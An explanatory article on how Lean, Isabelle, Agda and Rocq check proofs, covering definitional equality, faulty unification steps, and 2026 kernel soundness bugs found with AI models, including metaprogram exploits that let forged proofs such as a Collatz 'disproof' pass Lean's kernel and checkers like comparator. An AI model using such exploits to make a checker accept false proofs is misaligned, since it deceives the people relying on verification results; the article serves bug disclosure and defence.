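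(Authors can avoid a slow computation in the kernel with `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts its answer. That makes the compiler part of the trusted base. Carneiro calls the underlying feature "unsound by design", because an author can replace the compiled code with code that does something else. Mathlib avoids it.)

To decide whether two terms are equal, the kernel runs the fastest tests first. It checks whether they are the same object in memory, or whether it has already found them equal. It then computes each term only until its outermost symbol is visible. It treats two proofs of the same statement as equal without comparing them, a rule called proof irrelevance. If both terms apply the same definition, the kernel compares their inputs before it unfolds anything. If they apply different definitions, it unfolds the one higher in the chain of definitions, since that one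 may be built from the other. If none of these steps shows that the terms are equal, the kernel reports failure, but Carneiro notes that this doesn't prove they are different.

This procedure cannot be made complete, because definitional equality in Lean's type theory is undecidable, as Carneiro showed in a 2019 master's thesis. The argument uses proof irrelevance and recursion that relies on a proof that some process must end. Roughly, suppose h is the false assumption that counting up from 0 must eventually stop. Using h, we can define a search that tests whether a given program has halted by step 0, then by step 1, and so on, and returns "true" once it has. Each further step needs a new proof that counting stops, and proof irrelevance makes any such proof as good as another. So search 0 h is definitionally equal to "true" exactly when the program halts, and a procedure that decided every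 such comparison would solve the halting problem.

### Two accepted equations and a rejected third

Lean's kernel therefore only approximates the ideal relation, and the approximation isn't transitive. Carneiro gave an example written for Lean 3, the previous version of the system, in *What is the subject reduction debate?* (2022), a discussion that Jason Rute started on Lean's forum.

Let h be an assumed proof that every chain of steps down from some object x must end, and let f be a function defined by recursion on such proofs that always returns 1. The kernel can't compute f h to 1, because the computation depends on how the proof was built and h is only an assumption. Now let inv h be a proof of the same statement that takes h apart and reassembles it. The outermost step of inv h is explicit, so f (inv h) computes to 1.

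| Comparison | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f (inv h) = 1 | accepted | the left side computes to 1 |
| f (inv h) = f h | accepted | inv h and h prove the same statement |
| f h = 1 | rejected | f h doesn't compute any further |

The third equation follows from the other two, and the ideal relation includes it. An author can still get the kernel to accept it by writing in the middle step, first proving f (inv h) = 1 and then presenting that proof as a proof of f h = 1. The kernel can do each of these comparisons.

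The same gap can affect tactics. Carneiro's thread includes a proof in which the tactic `dsimp` replaces part of a term with something definitionally equal to it. Each replacement is correct, but the resulting term no longer type-checks, and Lean's error message makes the tactic look buggy. The mathematicians in the discussion weren't worried. Patrick Massot pointed out that every example so far had been built for the purpose. Carneiro had come close to the problem only a handful of times in all his work with Lean. He found it much more common for Lean to check x = y and y = z quickly but take far too long to check x = z.

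A rejected equation can't make a theorem false, but it is dangerous for other code to assume that the comparison is transitive. Lean's kernel used to store successful comparisons in a structure that merged all terms found equal into one group. Lean's release notes list this structure as the source of a soundness fault. According to the Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the replacement prevents stored results from making a comparison succeed when it would fail without them.

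Some comparisons never finish. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand showed that a proof in a theory like Lean's can reproduce the endless computation of (λx. x x) (λx. x x), which simple types exclude. Their construction converts a proof from one type to another using the axiom that equivalent statements are equal. Carneiro turned it into a one-line Lean example about ordinary numbers on which the comparison runs forever. In practice, the kernel has timeouts and depth limits in many places. Lean4Lean stops after 1,000 nested calls of its main functions, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib. In the 2022 thread, Carneiro described the worst-case complexity of comparisons that do finish as "the fastest growing computable function I know how to describe".

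### Valid arguments that Lean turns down

Most false rejections happen earlier, in the elaborator, and a language model will meet them far more often than the cases above.

Lean can fail to confirm an equation that holds because it reaches a resource limit. By default, it stops elaborating a declaration after 200,000 "heartbeats", a measure based on memory allocation so that the limit doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. Unfolding the wrong definition first can be enough to reach the limit. The author can raise the limit, split the proof into lemmas, or state an intermediate step.

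To save time, many tactics also refuse to unfold most definitions. Suppose double n is defined as n + n, and a model tries to prove double n = 2 * n with this:

```
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  rw [Nat.two_mul]
```

The rewrite turns the goal into `double n = n + n`. The `rw` tactic then tries to close the goal by computing, but it doesn't unfold `double`, so Lean reports an unsolved goal. Adding `rfl`, which does unfold it, completes the proof.

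A metavariable may also never get a value. A model that writes `List.length [] = 0` as an intermediate claim hasn't specified the type of the list's elements. The claim is true for every type, so nothing in it determines which one to use. Lean reports that it can't infer the type, and the model has to supply it, for example by writing `([] : List Nat)`. Twelf's ambiguity error has the same cause.

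Rewriting and induction need a motive, which is the predicate that the step applies to. The earlier Isabelle example, proving Q a a from `eq : b = a` and `h : Q b a`, goes wrong in Lean too. The tactic `rw [← eq]` replaces both occurrences of a, as Isabelle's first unifier did, and stating the motive again solves the problem:

```
exact Eq.subst (motive := fun x => Q x a) eq h
```

Dependent types cause a more confusing version of this error. Suppose v is a list whose type records its length n, the goal is P n v, and the author wants to rewrite with n = m. Replacing n with an arbitrary x gives P x v, which isn't well typed because v still has length n. Lean rejects the rewrite with the message "motive is not type correct". The mathematics may be fine, and replacing n throughout the context, including in the type of v, often works.

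Proofs also stop working when Lean changes. Several options, with names beginning `backward.isDefEq`, restore older unification behaviour for proofs that relied on it. Checkers can stop working for the same reason. In December 2025 TongKe Xue ran the independent checker nanoda on Lean's own library, and nanoda reported an error. In *docs for kernel type checking rules for Lean.Expr* (2025), nanoda's developer traced the error to a recent change in how Lean's kernel handles text strings. A newer branch of nanoda then accepted all 131,241 declarations. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that large libraries come to depend on certain comparisons being fast in the official kernel, so another correct checker can be far too slow on the same proofs. Sonanoda wrongly rejects two of the Arena's 102 valid tests, both because it expects the entries in its input file to be numbered in order.

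### What this does to pass rates

*ProofBridge* (2025), which presents a system for translating ordinary mathematical proofs into Lean, describes acceptance by Lean's type checker as the standard measure for AI systems that write Lean proofs. A correct argument that Lean rejects therefore counts as a failure, just as a wrong argument does. The pass rate measures how often a model produces a script that a particular version of Lean accepts within particular limits, so two models tested with different versions or time limits may get different scores for equally good mathematics.

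The effect of these rejections on a model's score depends on the number of attempts. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts contain a correct argument, and Lean rejects a third of those for technical reasons. With one attempt per problem, the model scores 20% instead of 30%, but with 32 independent attempts it would score above 99.9% either way. Attempts by one model are rarely independent, however. If the model never specifies the motive for a rewrite, it will fail the same way every time. A model that can read the error and revise its proof is more likely to succeed.

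The error messages don't show how many failures are false rejections. A type mismatch can come from a wrong lemma or from a correct lemma with a badly inferred input. To measure that share, someone would have to repair the rejected scripts without changing their reasoning and count how many then pass.

Definitional equality also affects scores when an evaluation checks the statement. *ProofBridge* first tests whether a model's theorem is definitionally equal to a reference version, then runs a limited search for a proof that the two are equivalent. The search is limited because any two true theorems are equivalent, so an unlimited search could match a model's theorem with an unrelated one. A correct translation can pass or fail the first test depending on the order of the terms in a sum, since n + 0 = n is definitionally equal to n = n but 0 + n = n isn't.

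### Lean4Lean

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean, with an unfinished proof that the checker is correct. Its code follows the official C++ kernel step by step, so the two tend to share faults. This makes Lean4Lean less useful as an independent check, but it also means that proofs about Lean4Lean are evidence about the official kernel. On a laptop, Lean4Lean checked Mathlib and its dependencies in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the C++ kernel.

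Carneiro has proved the main body of the checker correct, including the functions that infer types, evaluate terms and compare them. If the comparison function returns true, the terms are definitionally equal, and if the checker infers a type for a term, the term has that type. These theorems don't limit false rejections, because a checker that rejected everything would also satisfy them.

The attempt to prove these theorems exposed a soundness fault. Lean stores a short summary with each expression, which includes the number of enclosing variables the expression refers to. The summary has only 20 bits for that number. When the number was too large, the code printed an error and continued with a summary of zero, which meant "no variables", so other code skipped work it should have done. A related overflow affected universe levels. An attacker could hide a level variable by wrapping it in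 about 16.8 million layers that change nothing, and then derive that two different universes are equal. Carneiro found the fault on paper, by asking why a lemma couldn't be proved. The faulty code is part of the expression format that the kernel shares with the elaborator, so rechecking a term with the official kernel would not have helped.

Lean's developers fixed the fault by making the program crash when the number is too large. The correctness proof still has to assume something about that number that is strictly false in Lean's logic, but no expression that could disprove this assumption can arise when the program runs.

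A larger gap is that the proof doesn't yet cover inductive types, which an author defines by listing how to build their members. Since Nat is an inductive type, the verified part can't yet account for an ordinary theorem about numbers from start to finish. Another is that the proof doesn't cover the function that adds a new theorem to the ones already accepted.

The finished parts also rely on conjectures about Lean's type theory. One is that any two types of the same term are definitionally equal. Another is that if two function types are definitionally equal, so are their input types and their output types. Carneiro's thesis contained a proof of both, but one lemma was wrong. The proof sorted typing derivations into levels and needed a substitution to stay within the higher of the two levels involved, but the levels add. *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (2026) proves results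 of this kind for a smaller type theory, with machine-checked versions in Lean, Rocq and Agda. Work on the full theory was still under way in September 2026, according to *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026).

The mistake doesn't undermine the argument that Lean's logic is consistent, because Carneiro's thesis reaches that result another way. The thesis shows that Lean 3 is consistent if standard set theory with some additional large infinite sets is consistent. Lean 4 has since added features that the original proof doesn't cover, and nobody had formalised the soundness proof as of January 2026, according to the abstract of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency outright, so even a finished Lean4Lean will depend on some assumption from outside Lean.

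MetaRocq, the equivalent project for Rocq, has gone further with its proofs. Its developers have proved that their checker accepts all valid terms of the theory it covers and no others. No one can prove this for Lean's theory as it stands, because its definitional equality is undecidable. But MetaRocq's checker is less developed and can't yet process Rocq's standard library, partly because it lacks the eta rule.

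## False theorems that faulty unification steps would let through

Rechecking the unifier's answer guards against its mistakes, and a single wrong step is usually enough to prove something false in a few lines. In the first examples below, one step of the unifier is faulty, the rest of the system is correct, and the proof's author works backwards from a goal, as in Isabelle. Isabelle's real unifier rejects all of these faulty steps.

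### An unknown inside its own value

"Everybody loves somebody" doesn't imply that there is one person whom everybody loves. If there are two people and each loves only themselves, the first statement is true and the second is false.

An automatic prover that uses resolution would try to derive the second statement by assuming the first, assuming the opposite of the second, and looking for a contradiction. It writes f(x) for somebody whom x loves. The opposite of the second statement is that for every person y, somebody doesn't love y, and the prover calls that somebody g(y). The two assumptions become

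loves(?x, f(?x)) and not loves(g(?y), ?y)

The two clauses contradict each other if their "loves" expressions unify. That requires ?x = g(?y) and ?y = f(?x), so ?y = f(g(?y)). The occurs check rejects this equation because no finite term contains itself. Without the check, the prover would derive a contradiction and so "prove" the false implication. Most Prolog systems omit the check by default. Assigning a value to an unknown then takes one step, however large the value is, whereas the check has to read the whole value.

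Without the occurs check, a proof assistant could accept a proof that some number equals its own successor. To prove ∃n. n = n + 1, a user can leave n open, which gives the subgoal ?n = ?n + 1, and then try reflexivity, ?x = ?x. Matching the left sides sets ?x to ?n, and matching the right sides then requires ?n = ?n + 1. A unifier without the occurs check would set ?n to ?n + 1 and report success. Isabelle's ordinary kernel would then remove the subgoal and record the theorem, and subtracting n from both sides gives 0 = 1. Writing out the value of ?n in full would never finish, but the kernel would not need to do so because ?n no longer occurs in the theorem.

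Lean's kernel would reject the proof, because the proof term must contain an actual number t in place of ?n. Reflexivity proves t = t, which doesn't match the goal t = t + 1 for any t.

Isabelle's occurs check includes a precaution against a less obvious cycle. In Isabelle, two unknowns can have the same name but different types, and they then count as different unknowns. Suppose one ?x has a type that is still unknown, ?'a, another ?x has type T, and the unifier reaches

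?x = f ?x

with the first ?x on the left and the second on the right. A check that compared types as well as names would find no cycle. If a later equation set ?'a to T, however, the two would become the same unknown, and its value would contain itself. A comment in Paulson's code explains that the check therefore ignores types and compares only names. This can rule out an equation whose two unknowns would have stayed different, but losing a solution doesn't make a theorem false.

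### A bound variable outside its scope

Paulson's 1989 paper has a simpler pair of statements that differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

∀x. ∃y. x = y and ∃y. ∀x. x = y

The statement ∀x. ∃y. x = y is true, since y can be x itself. To prove it, an author fixes an arbitrary x and then leaves y open. The value of y may depend on x, so the subgoal is ⋀x. x = ?f x. Isabelle lifts reflexivity over x, which turns it into ⋀x. ?g x = ?g x, and unification sets both ?g and ?f to the identity function.

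In the second statement, the author has to choose y before x is introduced, so the subgoal is ⋀x. x = ?y. Reflexivity again makes ?g the identity function, which leaves

λx. x = λx. ?y

This equation has no unifier under the scope rule. A faulty unifier that set ?y to x would let Isabelle's kernel accept as a theorem that some y equals every x. If x and y are truth values, that y would have to equal both true and false, so true would equal false and every statement would be provable.

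Paulson's version of Huet's search avoids this because imitation copies only constants, so a bound variable has to come from one of the unknown's inputs. Since ?y has no inputs, the search has nothing to try. The code can also assign a whole term to an unknown at once, but only when the unknown receives every bound variable in scope. According to a comment in the code, this restriction makes a separate test for out-of-scope variables unnecessary.

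The 1986 version of Isabelle relied on the occurs check instead. It replaced the x of "for all x" with a new constant labelled with the unknowns in the statement. In the second example, the subgoal would be x{?y} = ?y, where the braces hold the label. Setting ?y to x{?y} would put ?y inside its own value, so the occurs check rejects it. Without that check, this version could have proved that some y equals every x.

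A checker for finished terms would find the escaped variable. The term would use x as the value of y outside any λ that introduces x, so x would be free there. Lean's kernel rejects free variables, although its check for them had a gap until July 2026. If an outer λ introduced another variable called x, the checker would treat the two as different variables and reject the equation between them.

### A value of the wrong type

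Let `unit` be a type with exactly one element. Then the lemma

?u = ?v, where ?u and ?v have type `unit`

is true, because any two elements of `unit` are the same. Suppose the goal is 0 = 1 for natural numbers, and a faulty unifier ignores types. It sets ?u to 0 and ?v to 1, both sides match symbol for symbol, and Isabelle's kernel records 0 = 1.

This breaks the rule that a term must have the same type as the variable it replaces. In Isabelle, resolution guarantees that the two terms have the same type at the start, since both are statements. The unifier then enforces the rule by comparing types whenever it meets two constants with the same name, and again before it assigns a value to an unknown. In this example it would stop at the equals signs because, although they have the same name, one compares elements of `unit` and the other compares numbers.

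A proof term for this step would apply the lemma to 0 and 1. Lean's kernel and an LF checker would reject it at the first input, because 0 doesn't have type `unit`. Replaying an Isabelle proof term would also fail, because the basic rule for ⋀ allows only values of the variable's type.

### A lost equation

The trivial lemma ?F 0 = ?F 0 holds for every function ?F. Using it to prove 0 = 1 would require

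?F 0 = 0 and ?F 0 = 1

Each equation has a solution on its own. The identity function and the function that always returns 0 both solve the first, and the function that always returns 1 solves the second. The equations have no common solution, because a function can't return two different values for the same input.

Neither equation is a higher-order pattern, so a solver like Twelf's would postpone both. Abel and Pientka's *Extensions to Miller's Pattern Unification for Dependent Types and Records* includes postponement among its extensions. Any unifier that postpones equations has to keep track of them until it solves or reports them. If a faulty unifier set ?F to the identity function and dropped the second equation, Isabelle's kernel would record 0 = 1 as a theorem. Substituting the identity function for ?F shows the mistake, because the lemma then proves 0 = 0.

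Twelf rejects a declaration if any equations remain unsolved. According to *Generic Level Polymorphic N-ary Functions* (2021), Agda, another proof assistant, highlights in yellow the parts of the user's code where it can't solve an unknown or can't satisfy the equation required by `refl` (Agda's proof that something equals itself).

Isabelle's flex-flex pairs are also leftover equations, but constant functions always solve them, because Isabelle's basic logic assumes that every type has at least one element. The logic also needs this assumption to be consistent. Its rules let one prove that if every statement is true for every x, then every statement is true. If x ranged over an empty type, the condition would hold automatically, since there would be no x to test, and the logic would prove everything.

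A pair can have a solution and still be unsafe to drop. Suppose the goal is ?F 0 = ?G 1. Reflexivity proves it on the condition that ?F 0 = ?G 1, so the result is correct but useless. Without the condition, the theorem would apply to all functions ?F and ?G, and setting both to the identity function would give 0 = 1. A unifier can safely drop a flex-flex pair only if the pair's unknowns occur nowhere else in the theorem or the remaining conditions. It can't safely drop ?F 0 = 1 in the earlier example, even though ?F doesn't occur in the theorem 0 = 1.

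### A correct answer that the author didn't mean

A unifier can return a valid solution that the author didn't intend. Suppose an author leaves out the function in the claim "this function returns 0 when its input is 0", meaning the identity function, and the unifier fills in the function that always returns 0. The equation ?F 0 = 0 holds, the types agree, and the resulting theorem is true, so there is no error for a checker to detect.

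Unifiers that fill in omitted inputs often risk choosing a value the user didn't intend, because this lets them find answers more often. Cockx and Devriese explain in *Proof-relevant unification* (2018) that some assume a defined function gives equal results only for equal inputs, and some follow the user's hints about which solution to prefer. Either method can produce an unintended value, but this matters only if the value is part of the theorem's statement.

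The table shows what would happen in each design if the unifier made one of these mistakes and everything else worked correctly.

| Fault in the unifier | What it would "prove" | Isabelle's ordinary kernel | Isabelle with proof terms replayed | Lean's kernel | LF checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No occurs check | Some n equals n + 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Variable out of scope | Some y equals every x | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
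| Value of the wrong type | 0 = 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Lost equation | 0 = 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Valid but unintended value | Nothing false | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The last three columns agree because all three designs check a finished term that contains the unifier's values. The LF column doesn't cover Twelf's totality checks, which rule out cases when unification fails and leave no term to check. Agda has relied on its unifier in a similar way, and its users have found inconsistencies as a result.

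### Proofs by cases in Agda

Agda is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and its type theory is similar to Lean's. According to *Extended Abstract* (2026), modern languages of this kind often use unification for two purposes. One is to fill in unknowns, and the other is to process definitions by cases, known as pattern matching. (The paper proposes using the machinery for the second purpose to help with the first, particularly to find the property in a proof by induction.)

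Cockx and Devriese illustrate the second purpose with `tail`, a function that removes the first element of a list. The type of a list records its length. The empty list `nil` has length 0, and `cons` puts an element in front of a list of length m to make one of length m + 1. The function `tail` accepts only lists of length n + 1 for some n, and it returns a list of length n.

Agda checks both ways to build a list. For `nil`, it tries to unify 0 with n + 1 and fails, so the author doesn't have to write that case. For `cons`, it unifies m + 1 with n + 1 and gets m = n, so the rest of the list has the right length. A proof by cases is the same kind of function, so a wrongly reported failure is as dangerous here as in Twelf's coverage checking.

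Wrongly reporting success can be just as harmful, even when the answer passes the usual test of substituting the values and comparing the two sides. Any value that fits can fill in an omitted input, but in a proof by cases the author writes a single case that has to cover every solution, so the answer must be the most general unifier.

A fault of this kind led to a proof of False in May 2009. *Proof of False* (Sicard-Ramírez, 2009) quotes the proof in full in a reply to Dan Doel. Doel had noticed that Agda accepted a proof that every function is injective, meaning that it never returns the same result for two different inputs. The injectivity proof assumes that f x = f y and considers the ways to prove it. The only way is `refl`, so Agda had to unify f x with f y, and it did so by setting x to y.

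This is a unifier, because both sides become f y. It isn't the most general one, because a function that ignores its input also makes the two sides equal when x and y are different. An acquaintance of Doel's used such a function to complete the proof of False. It acts on a type with two elements, X and Y, and always returns X. It returns the same result for both, so by Doel's "theorem" X = Y. But X and Y are different by definition, so Agda correctly found that no case could apply to a proof of X = Y, and it accepted that as a proof of False.

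Doel wasn't trying to break anything. Agda generated most of the first proof when he used its command for splitting a proof into cases, and he filled in the obvious remaining part. A language model working through Agda goals could have found the same proof, also without trying to exploit a bug. Sicard-Ramírez replied that the bug had been fixed three hours earlier.

### An inconsistency that needed an extra axiom

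In January 2015, a related fault appeared in an unreleased version of Agda. *Agda master is anti-classical, injective type constructors are back* (Abel 2015) defines a type SING F, whose only element is sing F, for every function F from types to types. Agda rejected a direct attempt to use an equation between an element of SING F and an element of SING G, because this required deriving F = G from SING F = SING G. But when Abel first split each element into cases, the two elements became sing F and sing G, and Agda then compared their inputs and derived F = G.

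From this Abel proved that SING is injective, so that different functions always give different types. That conflicts with Cantor's argument that there are too many functions from types to types to give each one a type of its own. Abel used a version of the argument that Chung-Kil Hur had published in 2010. In Agda, as in Lean, statements are types, so we can define a function D as follows:

- If A is SING F for some F, then D A is the negation of F A.
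- Otherwise, D A is true.

Let C be SING D. The first line applies to C, and because SING is injective, the F in that line must be D. So D C is its own negation, which is a contradiction.

The definition of D assumes that every type A either has the form SING F or doesn't. This is an instance of the law of excluded middle, which Agda doesn't assume but most mathematicians do. The fault therefore didn't let anyone prove False in Agda alone, but anyone who added excluded middle as an axiom could have proved anything. Two days later, in *Heterogeneous pattern matching incompatible with univalence* (2015), Abel reported fixing this problem, but a related conflict remained open.

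That conflict was with univalence, an axiom under which equivalent types are equal. Swapping true and false is an equivalence between the type Bool and itself, so univalence gives a proof of Bool = Bool that matches true with false. As a result, the pairs (Bool, true) and (Bool, false) are equal when the first part of a pair determines the type of the second. A unifier that compares the pairs part by part derives true = false and wrongly reports that the pairs can't be equal. The same report is correct if the second part always has type Bool, whatever the first part is. The equation is written the same way in both cases, so a unifier has to keep track of types to tell them apart.

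Agda's `--without-K` option is for people who want to use univalence. *Yet another way Agda --without-K is incompatible with univalence* (Cockx, 2014) traced another conflict between the two to the unifier, which seemed to apply one of its rules too freely. Agda's developers had responded to problems like these with special restrictions. These made the unifier hard to prove correct, and some made it fail on definitions it should have accepted.

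### A unifier that gives evidence for each step

Cockx and Devriese address this by requiring evidence for every unification step, as terms that Agda's own type theory can check. The evidence must show that the unifier's answer is correct and covers every solution.

Take the equation k + 1 = l + 1. A solution consists of two numbers, k and l, and a proof that k + 1 = l + 1. The unifier sets l to k and leaves k open, which amounts to a claim that each solution corresponds to exactly one number. The evidence for this claim has three parts:

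1. A function that turns any number k into a solution, namely k, k and a proof that k + 1 = k + 1. This shows that the unifier's answer solves the equation.
2. A function that turns any solution into a number, by keeping k and discarding the rest.
3. Proofs that applying one function and then the other always returns the original number or solution.

The third part shows that the unifier hasn't missed a solution. The two functions take k, l and a proof and return k, k and a proof, so the evidence has to include an argument that k = l, which exists because adding one is injective. In the 2009 example, the argument would have to show that x = y whenever f x = f y. This is false for a function that ignores its input, so nobody could have supplied the evidence.

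The evidence that an equation has no solution is a function that turns any solution into a contradiction. For example, the function for 0 = n + 1 uses a property that is true of 0 and false of every number of the form n + 1. If 0 equaled n + 1, replacing 0 with n + 1 would turn a true statement into a false one.

Cockx and Devriese prove five basic rules in this way:

| Rule | Example | Result | Condition |
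|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | x = t | set x to t | x doesn't occur in t |
| Deletion | t = t | remove the equation | any two proofs of t = t are equal |
| Injectivity | m + 1 = n + 1 | m = n | both sides use the same constructor |
| Conflict | 0 = n + 1 | no solution | the two sides use different constructors |
| Cycle | n = n + 1 | no solution | one side is strictly inside the other |

A constructor is a basic way to build a member of a type, such as `nil` and `cons` for lists. The occurs check appears twice in the table, as the condition on the solution rule and as the cycle rule, which comes with a proof that no member of a type built this way can contain itself. The deletion rule's condition conflicts with univalence, which gives two different proofs of Bool = Bool, so the rule is available only for types that satisfy the condition.

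The conflict rule also applies only when both constructors have been given all their inputs. Suppose `left` and `right` are constructors that each take an element of an empty type. These two functions agree on every input, because there are no inputs. Treating them as different would contradict the principle that functions with the same results are equal. A 2015 bug report describes this mistake in Agda.

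The unifier applies a chain of rules and joins the evidence for each step into evidence for the whole answer. To handle equations like Abel's, it also records how the type of each equation depends on the equations before it. The equation sing F = sing G yields F = G only if its type depends on an equation between F and G themselves. In Abel's example, the earlier equation is between the types SING F and SING G, so the rule doesn't apply. If no rule applies to an equation, the unifier stops without declaring it impossible, and Agda rejects the definition. The author may have to rewrite a correct proof, but Agda doesn't drop a case that could occur.

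Cockx and Devriese rewrote Agda's unifier along these lines for version 2.5.1. The new version fixed one reported conflict with univalence and gave a more principled solution to five other reported problems, without adding special cases. Agda's test suite and standard library still passed. The old unifier also had to split every record (a group of values with named parts) into its parts before it started, which was slow for nested records. The new one splits a record only when needed, using a proved rule.

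However, the running program doesn't build all of the evidence. It computes the values for the unknowns, but doesn't explicitly build the function from solutions back to the remaining unknowns. When it needs that function, it recovers the values by matching. So Agda's users still have to trust that the code follows the rules that Cockx and Devriese proved.

The evidence could be checked if Agda translated each definition by cases into eliminators, the basic rules for case analysis and induction that come with each type. Cockx and Devriese show how to express their unification rules using eliminators. *Well-Scoped Locally Nameless Representation of Syntax* (2026), which presents an Agda library for bound variables, takes "on trust" that eliminators could in principle replace its pattern matching. It notes that a translation to Lean would replace the pattern matching this way, because Lean's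 kernel requires eliminators. In Lean, Doel's proof would have needed a term that derives x = y from f x = f y for an arbitrary function f. No such term exists, so the kernel would have rejected any term a faulty unifier produced for this step.

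## Kernel faults found with AI in 2026

A kernel fault threatens soundness if it lets someone prove False, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. During 2026, language models became good at finding such faults in Rocq, in Lean and in the independent checkers for Lean. Lean's official kernel has no unifier, but one of its faults was in a check that guards against a unification mistake, and another was in the test for definitional equality.

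### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin ran Claude Opus 4.6 for about 72 hours, with hints from experts, to search for proofs of False. The model found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in the independent checker nanoda and one in Lean4Lean.

The Rocq proofs mainly used faults in the termination checker and the module system. Rocq's kernel accepts functions that call themselves, and proofs are functions, so a proof can also call itself. This is ordinary induction if every call is on a smaller input. Otherwise the argument may be circular, and a "proof" of False could just call itself. The termination checker has to reject such proofs while allowing definitions whose inputs shrink in indirect ways. Lean's kernel has no termination checker, because the elaborator first translates recursive definitions into eliminators. The module system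 lets users put a group of definitions behind an interface, and Rocq's kernel has to check that the group provides what the interface specifies. Neither check involves solving for unknowns.

Stérin cautioned that Rocq had received better hints, so the results don't show that Lean's kernel was safer. Finding nothing in 72 hours was also weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sound. Over the next five months, people using newer models found several ways to prove False in it.

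### How comparator checks a proof

Lean already had a tool, SafeVerify, for checking proofs from untrusted sources. In January, Hanson (2026) posted *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, with a file that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and SafeVerify accepted it. A metaprogram in the file created a malformed number in the computer's memory. Lean's kernel computed that this number was neither less than or equal to a certain limit nor greater than it. One of these must hold for every natural number, so the proof could use the resulting contradiction.

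Comparator stops this attack because it writes the proof out as text and reads it back in, and the malformed number did not survive that process. The recipient supplies the statement, and the submitter supplies the proof. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, exports the result, and checks that the exported theorem matches the recipient's statement and uses only permitted axioms. A kernel in a separate process checks the proof. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation requires solutions to pass comparator.

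Comparator's separate process also protected against the fault that Patrick Hulin found in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap in the kernel's ban on free variables. According to Lean, a malicious metaprogram could exploit this gap only if it ran in the same process as the kernel.

Hulin's fault is relevant to unification because that ban catches variables that a faulty unifier has let out of their scope. However, Lean's notes describe only deliberate attacks, not a case in which an ordinary unification error got through.

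### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it.

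Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the fault. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after that, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026).

The fault was in the code for nested inductive types, whose definitions use the new type inside another type. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so its definition uses the tree type inside the list type. Lean's kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of the list type made for trees. Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of their constructors mention. A phantom parameter disappears from the copy, and the kernel never checked the term supplied for it. An author could put an ill-typed term there and use it to prove False.

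So the kernel had skipped a type check that it was supposed to repeat. The check was on a complete term, with nothing for a unifier to solve.

Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the fault, because Lean's elaborator checks these terms. An attacker needs a metaprogram that sends the definition directly to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura called this misguided. An attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. More fundamentally, the elaborator is untrusted, so soundness can't depend on it to reject bad terms. Openwall (2026) compared the danger to a software supply-chain attack, in which a project imports a malicious package and inherits its false results.

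Comparator alone didn't stop this one. The bad definition is an ordinary part of the proof, so it is exported with the rest, and the kernel makes the same mistake when it checks the exported copy.

### How the same proof got past nanoda

Nanoda checked the term that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version Kumar used had a separate fault in how it handled projections. A projection extracts one part of a structure, and its term names the structure type and the position of the part. That version of nanoda did not check that the named type was the right one. Kumar's proof put a term with a bad projection in the place that Lean's kernel skipped, and nanoda wrongly accepted it.

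Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both faults were found in the same month because models had just become strong enough to find them.

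The entry *CVE-2026-72844* in the US government's vulnerability database lists the missing projection check as a weakness in Lean's official kernel too, whereas de Moura mentions it only in nanoda.

### Faults that OpenAI's models found

De Moura said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted by Openwall). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found several more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) sorts them by whether they affect people who use comparator. One mistake that affects these users was that the kernel didn't always recognise universe level expressions that can turn out to denote Prop, the universe of statements.

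In August, Selsam reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with OpenAI's internal models. One used the kernel's old cache of successful comparisons, which grouped equal terms together and so accepted some equations that the equality test alone would have rejected. These extra equations were all true, because the ideal equality relation is transitive. But the cache was dangerous because it made the result of a comparison depend on which comparisons the kernel had made before.

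For each inductive type, the kernel generates an induction principle and rules for computing with it. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), a specially built definition used the changing answers to create a mismatch between the two. The principle required an induction hypothesis that the computation rule left out, which made it possible to prove False. The Lean Kernel Arena now has a test that reproduces this. This was the 2026 fault most closely related to unification, since unifiers also compare terms. But it arose in comparing two complete terms, which any checker has to do however the unknowns were filled in.

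Another fault concerned proof irrelevance. The statement that some number is greater than 3 can be proved using 4 or using 5, and Lean treats the two proofs as equal. If a function could extract the number from a proof, 4 would have to equal 5. The kernel therefore doesn't allow data to be extracted from proofs, so it must compute whether a term's type is a statement. This computation sometimes got stuck, and the kernel then treated the type as if it weren't a statement and allowed the extraction. It now rejects the term.

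The third fault was in Lean's memory management. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the data in use.

### A unification fault outside the kernel

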